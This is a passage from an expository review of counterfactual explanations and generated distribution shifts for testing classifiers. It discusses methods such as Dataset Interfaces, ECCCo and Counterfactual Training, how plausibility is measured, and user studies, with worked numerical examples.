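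*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) lets the user describe the shift in words, such as "in the grass". The system generates new images instead of editing existing photographs, and is designed to match the original dataset in everything except the requested shift. Prompting a text-to-image model with "a photo of a dog in the grass" may not do this, because the model may generate different breeds from those in the dataset.

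They use Textual Inversion to tie the generator to the dataset. A text-to-image model turns each word of a request into a list of numbers. For each class, Textual Inversion adds an invented word, S\*, and searches for the numbers that best help the model remove noise from that class's training photographs when the request is "a photo of a S\*". The model stays unchanged. The user can then ask for "a photo of a S\* in the grass".

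The generator sometimes leaves out the object or the shift, so Vendrow and colleagues filtered the pictures with CLIP, an image-text matching model. They set the object threshold so that 80% of real photographs of the class would pass, and chose the shift threshold by looking at examples. About 80% of the pictures requested "in the grass" passed both tests, compared with 63% of those "in the beach". Crowd workers found the requested object and shift more often in the generated pictures than in image search results, and filtering improved the pictures further.

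Plates provided the clearest case of an unwanted change. When Vendrow and colleagues asked the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion for plates in the grass, an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of them. When they replaced "plate" with the invented word for ImageNet's plates, its accuracy fell only from 90% to 75%. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while those Stable Diffusion generated from the ordinary word were almost always empty. When they used the invented word to generate empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. They also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, to confirm that emptiness caused the errors.

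The CLIP filter would not have revealed this, because an empty plate matches "a photo of a plate". The filter could also make a test too easy. One real photograph in five falls below the threshold for the object, and the pictures it removes may be the ones that classifiers find hardest.

Vendrow and colleagues then tested many ImageNet classifiers on 23 shifts, measuring how much each shift reduced accuracy on average and how much of an improvement on ordinary pictures carried over to shifted ones. The "in the water" and "studio lighting" shifts reduced accuracy by similar amounts, but more accurate classifiers gained more on the pictures in water than on those in studio lighting. Improvements generally carried over better to new backgrounds than to new lighting, a difference that a single average over all shifts would hide.

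A prompt such as "in the fog" leaves the density of the fog to the generator. *CNS-Bench* (2025) also uses Textual Inversion to match ImageNet, but makes its shifts continuous. A tester can therefore increase a change gradually and look for the point where a classifier fails.

### Checking generated shifts against real ones

Generated images are useful for testing only if models respond to them as they would to real ones. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) checked this for medical images, using a generative model that treats scanner type as one cause of an X-ray's appearance. The model infers a code for everything else about the image, then rebuilds the image from that code with a different scanner type. This is meant to change the X-ray's appearance while keeping the patient's anatomy the same.

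They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one scanner manufacturer. They compared the change in performance on edited images with the change on real images from the other manufacturer, matched for patients' ages and the share with pneumonia. They repeated this for a change in patients' recorded sex, for changes in both sex and manufacturer, and for classifiers that rate breast density in mammograms. The table shows how closely the changes predicted from edited images correlated with the real ones. The simple edits altered brightness, contrast, sharpness or blur.

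| Shift | Generated edits | Best simple edit | Generated edits predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.47 | 83% |
| Both, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

For mammograms, the generated edits underestimated some of the real drops in performance, especially for one scanner.

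The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. Nine of the 18 classifiers were trained on each manufacturer's images, and performance fell when moving from one manufacturer to the other and rose in the reverse direction. Predicting that fall and rise is enough to produce a high correlation. Stammel and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of classifiers that the two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Of the 153 pairs, 81 combine classifiers trained on different manufacturers' images. A test that got both directions right but ranked the classifiers within each group at random would score 81/153, or 0.53, on average. The actual score was 0.49. For scanners, the edits therefore predicted whether a change would help or harm, but there is little sign that they predicted which of several similar classifiers would do best. For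 recorded sex the score was 0.70, which suggests that the edits did somewhat better there.

The generative model's training data also included images from both manufacturers. These images don't need diagnoses, so they are easier to collect, but the model cannot predict the effects of a scanner that is not represented in that data.

### Learning which changes to allow

A tester may want to know the worst that ordinary changes in lighting can do, not just their average effect. This requires a set of permitted changes to search. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn such a set from pairs of pictures, one clean and one changed. For the stop sign, a fixed camera could photograph the junction on clear and foggy days. A generator g learns to turn the clean picture x into the changed one with the help of a code z, and the set contains everything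 it can produce from short codes:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : |z| ≤ ε }

This replaces the ball of pixel changes with a ball of codes. As with the pixel ball, attackers can search it and developers can use it for adversarial training.

Wong and Kolter define two properties that a good set should have, and prove that a well-trained conditional variational autoencoder, their choice of generator, has both:

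- Necessary subset: for a real changed picture, the set contains something within a small error δ of it.
- Sufficient likelihood: if codes are drawn at random, real changed pictures have a high enough probability.

The first justifies using the set to look for worst cases, and the second justifies drawing random changes from it as extra training data.

The first proof relies on an encoder that, during training, takes both pictures in a pair and outputs a range of codes. Suppose these codes reproduce the changed picture with an average squared error of 0.9. In a region that contains 90% of them, the average error cannot exceed 0.9/0.9, or 1, so at least one code in the region has an error of 1 or less. Training also keeps the codes close to those that the generator predicts from the clean picture alone, which the proof uses to show that the region fits inside a ball of limited radius. The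 limits on error and radius get tighter as training improves, although Wong and Kolter note that real autoencoders may never reach the theoretical optimum.

Neither property ensures that every image in the set is realistic. The set of all possible images has the first property perfectly, because it contains every foggy photograph as well as every image of static. The second property excludes this set, since a random draw from it would almost never resemble fog. But even a set with both properties could contain some pictures that no weather would produce, or some in which the sign has become unreadable. For common corruptions of CIFAR-10 pictures, the best match in the learned set had an error of 0.005, compared with 0.029 for an average draw.

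In 2020, Wong and Kolter reported that training on learned sets made networks more robust to the worst corruptions and lighting in those sets, and also improved results on unattacked data. The main practical difficulty is collecting pairs. The generator that Stammel and colleagues used in 2026 doesn't need pairs because it learns from separate X-rays labelled with the scanner and the patient's recorded sex.

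### Using edits to show how two datasets differ

Edits like these can also help explain a shift that has already happened. An engineer may know that a model has become less accurate since the autumn without knowing what has changed in its inputs. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, propose explaining such a shift with a map that turns each old input into a new one.

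Suppose the brightness of pixels at the junction used to have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40, and now has a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 20. For bell-shaped distributions, the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, or 1,600 + 400 = 2,000. The simplest explanation is that every pixel became brighter by 40. Adding 40 to every old value leaves a squared distance of 400, so this explains 80% of the shift. Halving each old value and adding 90, as the fog did in the stop-sign example, explains all of it.

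Halving each value and subtracting the result from 190 would produce the same distribution of values, but it would make the bright parts of the scene dark. Many maps can connect the same two distributions, and Kulinski and Inouye prefer those that move the data as little as possible. This preference rules out the reversed picture here, but it is an assumption about simplicity, not evidence of what happened. They warn that their explanations may reflect correlations with hidden causes.

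The map is restricted to keep it readable, for example by letting it change only a few features or by giving each group of records its own shift. In US census data, women were on average 20 percentage points less likely than men to have a high income. Dividing the data into four groups revealed a much larger gap among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the chance was nearly 100% for men and 38% for women.

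For images, the explanation can be a set of pairs, each showing an image and its counterpart in the other dataset. Kulinski and Inouye trained an image-translation network on tissue slides from five hospitals. The pairs showed that each hospital had a characteristic level of staining, which was hard to see by comparing unrelated slides. The method is less reliable when the content changes. On faces, it failed to turn people wearing hats into bald people, so an engineer who relied on such pairs could miss such a change.

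*Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder and Hammer, 2020) had earlier used real records instead of generated ones to explain how data change over time. The method trains a classifier to predict which period a record comes from, then scores the record from 0 to 1 by how certain the prediction is. A record given equal probability of coming from either of two periods does not help describe the change, while one given a 90% probability of coming from one of them scores 0.53. The method selects typical records with high scores and matches each with a similar record from the other period.

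In one test, the data contained handwritten 1s and 3s before the change, 7s and 8s after it, and 4s throughout. The method ignored the 4s and tended to match 1s with 7s and 3s with 8s. The pairs correctly show which digits disappeared and which appeared, although no 1 turned into a 7. In another test, on Australian electricity prices, the method singled out two features, electricity demand in Victoria and transfers between states. The dataset had constant values for both before a new market opened in 1997, so part of the change the method found came from how missing data were filled in.

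### Whether only the fog has changed

Suppose a tester uses a generator to add fog to the stop-sign photograph, and the classifier's prediction changes to "speed limit". Before concluding that the fog caused the error, she needs to know whether the generator changed anything else.

She can start by checking the pixel values. In the earlier example, fog with a brightness of 180 changed the sign's red value from 200 to 190 and its green value from 30 to 105. Suppose the edited sign has a red value of 190 but a green value of 60. The red value implies that half the light got through the fog, while the green value implies 80%. No single fog density explains both, so the generator has also changed the sign's colour. Real fog also fades distant trees more than the sign, so a uniform grey layer over the whole picture would not be the change she asked for.

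Next, she can run the generator without requesting an edit. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 95% of the original photographs, 85% of those rebuilt without fog, and 70% of those rebuilt with fog. Ten of the 25 percentage points lost come from the rebuilding, so only the other 15 can be due to the requested edit.

The generator may also add things that tend to accompany fog, such as headlights and wet roads, just as C-VCE removed make-up from faces. These additions belong in a test of how the car will perform on foggy days, but not in a test of what fog alone does to the classifier. To separate the effects, she can generate headlights without fog and fog without headlights, as Vendrow and colleagues did with grass and empty plates. She can do this only for changes she has thought of.

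Real photographs can reveal the others. If a fixed camera has recorded the junction in fog, she can match those photographs with generated ones for time of day and traffic, and compare the classifier's accuracy on the two sets. She can also train a second classifier to tell real fog from generated fog. If it succeeds, matched pairs of the kind Hinder and Hammer use may show her what the generator gets wrong. If dense fog is too rare for this, she can make the comparison in light fog. Agreement there would not guarantee agreement in dense fog, but a large difference would be a good reason not to trust the generated pictures of either kind of fog.

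## The objection that plausibility constraints hide what a model has learned

Critics of plausibility constraints argue that the constraints make bad models look reasonable. If a faint pattern makes a classifier misread a stop sign, a search restricted to realistic pictures will miss that pattern and return something else, perhaps a rounder sign. The rounder sign looks more sensible, but it may reflect what the image generator learned about road signs more than what the classifier responds to.

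Tanay and Griffin's plane, where all natural images lie on the horizontal axis, shows how this can happen. A vertical boundary, x₁ = 0, and a tilted one, x₁ + 10x₂ = 0, label every natural image identically. Starting from the image at (1, 0), an unconstrained search returns (0, 0) for the vertical boundary and about (0.99, −0.10) for the tilted one. The second result shows that the tilted classifier depends mainly on x₂, which never varies in natural images. A search restricted to the axis returns (0, 0) for both, so the two explanations are the same even though a perturbation about a tenth as large can fool the tilted classifier. Artelt and Hammer's theorem about perfect classifiers generalizes this result.

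The objection applies more strongly to some methods than to others. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) distinguishes conditional generation from methods that use the classifier to guide a search through a generator's code. Conditional generation produces an image of the requested class without using the classifier. It learns from the data and does not capture the exact features that the classifier uses. A guided search does respond to the classifier, but it can only find changes that the generator can produce.

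### One classifier explained three ways

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, trained a small network on handwritten digits to an accuracy of over 90%, without trying to make it robust. They then used three methods to turn the same picture of a 9 into a 7:

- The search by Wachter and colleagues, which penalises distance, returned an image that was almost indistinguishable from the original 9.
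- A search that looks for inputs on which the model is confident, from *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021), returned something that looked like an adversarial example.
- REVISE, which searches the code of an autoencoder, returned a much more plausible 7.

The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7. All three therefore have full fidelity, meaning that they agree with the model's output, so fidelity doesn't show which one explains the network best. REVISE's image is the easiest to understand, but it depends on the autoencoder as well as the network. An engineer who saw only that image would not learn that the network also classifies a 9 as a 7 after a barely visible change.

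### Faithfulness and ECCCo

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the real distribution of the target class, p(x|y⁺), and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the model has learned for that class, p_θ(x|y⁺). Here θ stands for the model's parameters.

A classifier outputs probabilities for labels, not for inputs, so the distribution of inputs it has learned has to be inferred. A network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, before it calculates probabilities. Altmeyer and colleagues define the energy of an input for a class as the negative of that logit, so inputs with low energy are the most typical of the class according to the model. To sample from the learned distribution, they start with a random input and repeatedly move it towards lower energy, adding a little noise at each step. A counterfactual's average distance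 from these samples measures its unfaithfulness, and its average distance from real members of the class measures its implausibility.

Their method, ECCCo, needs no separate generator. It looks for an input x′ that minimises

classification loss + λ₁ · distance from x + λ₂ · energy of x′ + λ₃ · size of the prediction set

The first two terms are the same as in an ordinary counterfactual search. The energy term pulls x′ towards inputs that are typical of the target class under the distribution the model has learned.

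The last term comes from conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's prediction into a set of possible labels. The method scores how badly each label fits an input, then uses held-out data to find a cut-off that, say, 95% of correct labels pass. Several labels may pass for an ambiguous input. ECCCo uses a smooth version of membership in the set and penalises any total membership above 1. If "7" has a membership of 0.9 and "9" has 0.8, the penalty is 0.7. This pushes the search away from inputs for which the model's prediction is ambiguous.

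The table shows some of the 2023 results on California house prices for an ensemble of ordinary networks and an ensemble of joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as classify them. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Method | Ordinary networks, unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks, implausibility | Joint energy models, unfaithfulness | Joint energy models, implausibility |
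|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo without the energy term | 4.03 | 1.12 | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| ECCCo without the uncertainty term | 3.70 | 1.94 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

REVISE's explanations were equally plausible for both models, so their realism did not show that one model had learned the data much better than the other. ECCCo's explanations were implausible for the ordinary networks and fairly plausible for the joint energy models. These results are good evidence for the objection. They also show that plausibility and faithfulness need not conflict, since REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo when the model had learned a realistic distribution.

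Almost all of ECCCo's advantage here came from the energy term. A variant with a mild constraint, which searches only along the data's main directions of variation, reduced implausibility for the ordinary networks from 1.94 to 1.20 but raised unfaithfulness from 3.69 to 3.88.

The faithfulness measure favours ECCCo, because the measure uses low-energy samples and ECCCo searches for low energy. ECCCo's advantage was also tiny for the small network on handwritten digits, where its unfaithfulness was 0.243, compared with 0.248 for REVISE.

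A deeper problem is that an ordinary classifier's energy is partly arbitrary. With two classes, logits of 5 and 3 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do logits of 105 and 103. Ordinary training depends only on the difference between the logits, so the amount added to both can vary from input to input without affecting any prediction. Two networks that always make the same predictions could therefore have different energies, and ECCCo could explain them differently. Joint energy models avoid much of this ambiguity because their training also uses the energies.

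Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible explanations, but their results support a weaker claim. For a convolutional network, they show an example in which ECCCo turned a 3 into a plausible 5. However, ECCCo's average implausibility for that network was 0.387, worse than the 0.335 of the simple distance-based search.

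### Why robust classifiers give recognisable edits

If a faithful explanation looks like noise, developers can change the model instead of the explanation. Adversarial training often makes a model's faithful explanations look less like noise. In their 2026 paper on Counterfactual Training, Altmeyer and colleagues cite earlier evidence that more robust models have more meaningful counterfactuals. They suggest that adversarial training makes a model unlearn its sensitivity to meaningless changes, so those changes can no longer serve as explanations.

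The plane example shows why, since the shortest change across its tilted boundary is almost entirely vertical. Suppose adversarial training makes the classifier withstand any change of up to 0.9. A straight boundary through zero must then be steep enough that the shortest change moves the image at least 0.81 along the axis of natural images and at most 0.39 away from it. Even without a plausibility constraint, the search now changes the image mainly in a way that natural images vary.

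For photographs, this means a small pattern no longer flips the answer, so the search has to change larger structures, such as the shape of an ear. Salvatore and colleagues found something similar in the most robust networks they tested, where searches that started from static sometimes produced a recognisable horse or dog.

Oueslati and colleagues object that robust models are harder to train and often much less accurate. Using a robust model to generate explanations also risks explaining the wrong model. If a car uses an ordinary classifier, edits from a robust one show how a different classifier would have decided.

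*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) adapts the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, training a new model on plausible counterfactuals labelled with the class that the original model assigned to them. When the data contained misleading cues, the new model was more accurate than one trained on adversarial perturbations, both on familiar data and under distribution shift. Plausible counterfactuals can therefore be better training data, but this does not make them better descriptions of the original model, because the new model may have learned from realistic details that the original model ignored.

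### Counterfactual Training

Altmeyer and colleagues proposed Counterfactual Training in January 2026 to make a model's faithful explanations plausible. Its use of unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples is one part of the full objective, which training minimises:

classification loss + λ_div · (energy of real members − energy of counterfactuals) + λ_adv · loss on unfinished counterfactuals + λ_reg · squared energies

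The second term lowers the energy of real members of a randomly chosen target class and raises that of finished counterfactuals, so the model rates the real records as more typical. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two energies approach each other and the term has less effect. For each record, the third term uses the most heavily changed version in which no feature has moved by more than ε. The last term keeps the energies from growing too large.

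The researchers compared the method with ordinary training on nine datasets, using ECCCo without its uncertainty term to explain both models. Their first measure of implausibility is the average distance of the counterfactuals from real members of the target class. The second compares the counterfactuals as a group with the real members and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The table also shows how often the search found a change that reached the target class. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

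| Dataset | Reduction in implausibility, first measure | Reduction, second measure | Searches that succeeded, ordinary training | Searches that succeeded, Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (artificial) | 59% | 94% | 51% | 100% |
| Separate clusters (artificial) | 26% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Moons (artificial) | 20% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Overlapping clusters (artificial) | – | – | 98% | 86% |
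| Adult | – | 34% | 99% | 68% |
| California house prices | 11% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit-card defaults | 10% | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 100% | 94% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | – | 100% | 100% |

The largest improvements were on artificial data. On the real datasets, the first measure fell by at most 11%. The plausibility figures also include only successful searches, which matters for the Adult and credit-card default datasets, where about three in ten searches now failed. Altmeyer and colleagues expected some failures because the method removes easy but implausible solutions, and they say longer searches would succeed more often. An engineer may welcome this change, but an applicant gets no advice when the search fails.

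Robustness to attack also improved greatly on the real datasets, although accuracy on unaltered data fell substantially for Give Me Some Credit. The method can also discourage a model from relying on features people cannot change. When the researchers protected age, measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero in the credit-card model but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 in the Give Me Some Credit model, so developers cannot assume the protection has worked.

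Another result supports the objection to generators. Training on counterfactuals from REVISE instead of ECCCo usually led to smaller improvements and was more likely to increase implausibility. Counterfactuals that depend heavily on an autoencoder apparently provide less information about the model's flaws during training.

### How researchers measure plausibility

All these results depend on how one measures plausibility. The simplest measure is distance to real records, but averaging that distance over a whole class can be misleading. Suppose a class consists of three equally large groups at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 10. A record in the empty centre is about 5.8 from each group. A real member at one corner has an average distance of (0 + 10 + 10)/3, or 6.7, so it counts as less plausible than the record in the centre, which resembles no real record. Measuring distance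 to only the few nearest neighbours avoids this problem, as do local outlier scores, but both can penalise small groups.

For images, Van Looveren and Klaise proposed two scores based on autoencoders, IM1 and IM2. IM1 uses one autoencoder trained on the target class and another trained on the original class. Each reconstructs the counterfactual, and IM1 is the first one's error divided by the second's. Errors of 4 and 5, for example, give an IM1 of 0.8. A value below 1 suggests that the image looks more like the target class than the original class. IM2 compares the target-class autoencoder's reconstruction with that of an autoencoder trained on all classes.

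Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested whether such scores are better for realistic images. They compared the search by Wachter and colleagues, the prototype method, and a generative classifier, which uses one network to classify and produce images. They judged the generative classifier's edits the most realistic. The table includes an "oracle" score, the share of counterfactuals on which a second classifier agrees with the first. Lower is better for FID and IM1, and higher for the oracle score.

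| Method | Digits, FID | Digits, oracle | Faces, FID | Faces, IM1 | Faces, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by Wachter and colleagues | 50 | 73% | 206 | 0.98 | 83% |
| Prototype method | 308 | 38% | 484 | 0.99 | 33% |
| Generative classifier | 91 | 93% | 98 | 1.03 | 90% |

FID ranked the wrong method first on digits and the right one first on faces. IM1 scores on faces were nearly the same for all the methods, and slightly better for the least realistic edits. Hvilshøj and colleagues think these scores can miss adversarial changes because tiny changes hardly affect the reconstruction error or the features that FID compares. IM2 gave an almost completely black image a better score than a legible 8. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* left IM2 out because it scored junk data about the same as real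 data.

The generative classifier ranked first on the oracle score for both datasets, but that score measures whether a change also works on another model. A change that exposes a blind spot unique to one network will get a poor score, even though it is a true explanation of that network.

In the artificial dataset FakeMNIST, ten pixels in the top left corner determine the label and the digit is irrelevant, which makes it easier to check what an explanation should show. The generative classifier's counterfactuals changed the ten pixels but not the digit. The other two methods also altered the digit, which Hvilshøj and colleagues count as a mistake. It may be one, but those methods explained a different network, which may have been sensitive to the digit's pixels even though the digit does not predict the label. If so, the altered digit would accurately reflect a flaw in the network.

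### What people make of the explanations

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) argues that most claims about plausibility rest on intuition instead of user tests. It also points out that closeness is a doubtful substitute for plausibility unless the distance measure reflects how people judge similarity.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether plausible counterfactuals help people learn how a model behaves. In their experiment, 100 people played a game of feeding aliens combinations of five plants. A decision tree determined how much the number of aliens grew or shrank, and only three of the plants mattered. After every two choices, players saw how a different choice would have led to a better result. One group of players saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw only combinations that occurred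 in the training data.

Players learned less from the plausible examples than from the closest ones, although the two groups reported similar experiences. Kuhl and colleagues had expected the plausible examples to help more, because these examples would teach players what the data looked like. They suggest that a small change may seem more plausible to people than a larger one that produces a typical record. Small changes may also make it easier to see which plant mattered. However, the players had no prior knowledge of alien diets, and even the closest counterfactual was a readable list of plants. The result does not show that people would learn anything from imperceptible changes to an image.

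*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared seven automatic scores with ratings from 167 people. The participants rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility, understandability and satisfaction. Across all 85, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality. This score compares a record's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. Its correlation of 0.307 accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The correlation for distance to the five nearest training records was below 0.1 in absolute value.

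The pattern also differed between topics. According to the researchers, people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive ones for obesity. These interpretations assume that the researchers reversed the rating scale, on which 1 was best and 4 worst, before calculating the correlations. The correlations are weak either way. Combining scores did not reliably help either.

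The study had too few examples per topic to detect modest correlations reliably. All the counterfactuals also came from the prototype method, which already favours plausible records, so they may have varied too little in plausibility to show the scores' value. The study is better evidence against substituting these scores for human judgement than against plausibility itself.

Human ratings may not separate an explanation's feasibility from how much people like it overall. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) introduced a questionnaire in which people rate explanations for qualities such as feasibility, fairness and trust. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reports the ratings that 206 people gave to 30 scenarios, and excludes ten of the people for unreliable answers. All the qualities correlated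 positively with satisfaction. Feasible advice may satisfy people, but the 2024 paper suggests that people judge each explanation as a whole, so they may rate one they like highly on everything.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) collected people's counterfactuals for misclassified digits and doodles, and found that they differed from those generated by algorithms on measures of closeness and typicality.

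### What the explanation is for

Defenders of plausibility constraints reply that a person refused a loan needs to know about a change that is possible. Altmeyer and colleagues say that applicants who follow the advice should end up with credit profiles like those of people who repaid their loans. An explanation that describes an impossible person does not help them do this, even if it reflects the model accurately. This reply is convincing when the explanation is meant to help someone get a different decision. The advice still has to work on the bank's model, but it doesn't have to reveal all of the model's faults.

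An engineer debugging the model has a different aim but may also need readable edits. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that adversarial noise changes a decision without giving any information about the concepts the model relies on. If a plausible edit changes the prediction from "water bird" to "land bird" by replacing the lake with a forest, the engineer has a specific shortcut to investigate. The paper also recommends producing several different counterfactuals for each image, because a single one may show only one of the model's strategies.

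Plausible edits can reveal a shortcut, but a model may have one even when no edit looks suspicious, because the generator may be unable to produce the relevant change. C-VCE, for example, rarely added beards to women. The engineer should therefore run the search with and without the constraint and compare the distances. In the plane, both searches move the image by 1 when the boundary is vertical. When the boundary is tilted, the constrained search still moves the image by 1, but the unconstrained search moves it by only 0.1. This difference shows that the constraint has hidden a weakness, even if the unconstrained change looks like noise.

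Applicants sometimes need the unconstrained explanation too. Suppose a bank's model would have approved an applicant if she had been of a different race. A search limited to changes she could make would hold race fixed and might return a higher income instead. That may be enough if she only wants the loan, but it leaves out the evidence she needs to challenge the refusal.
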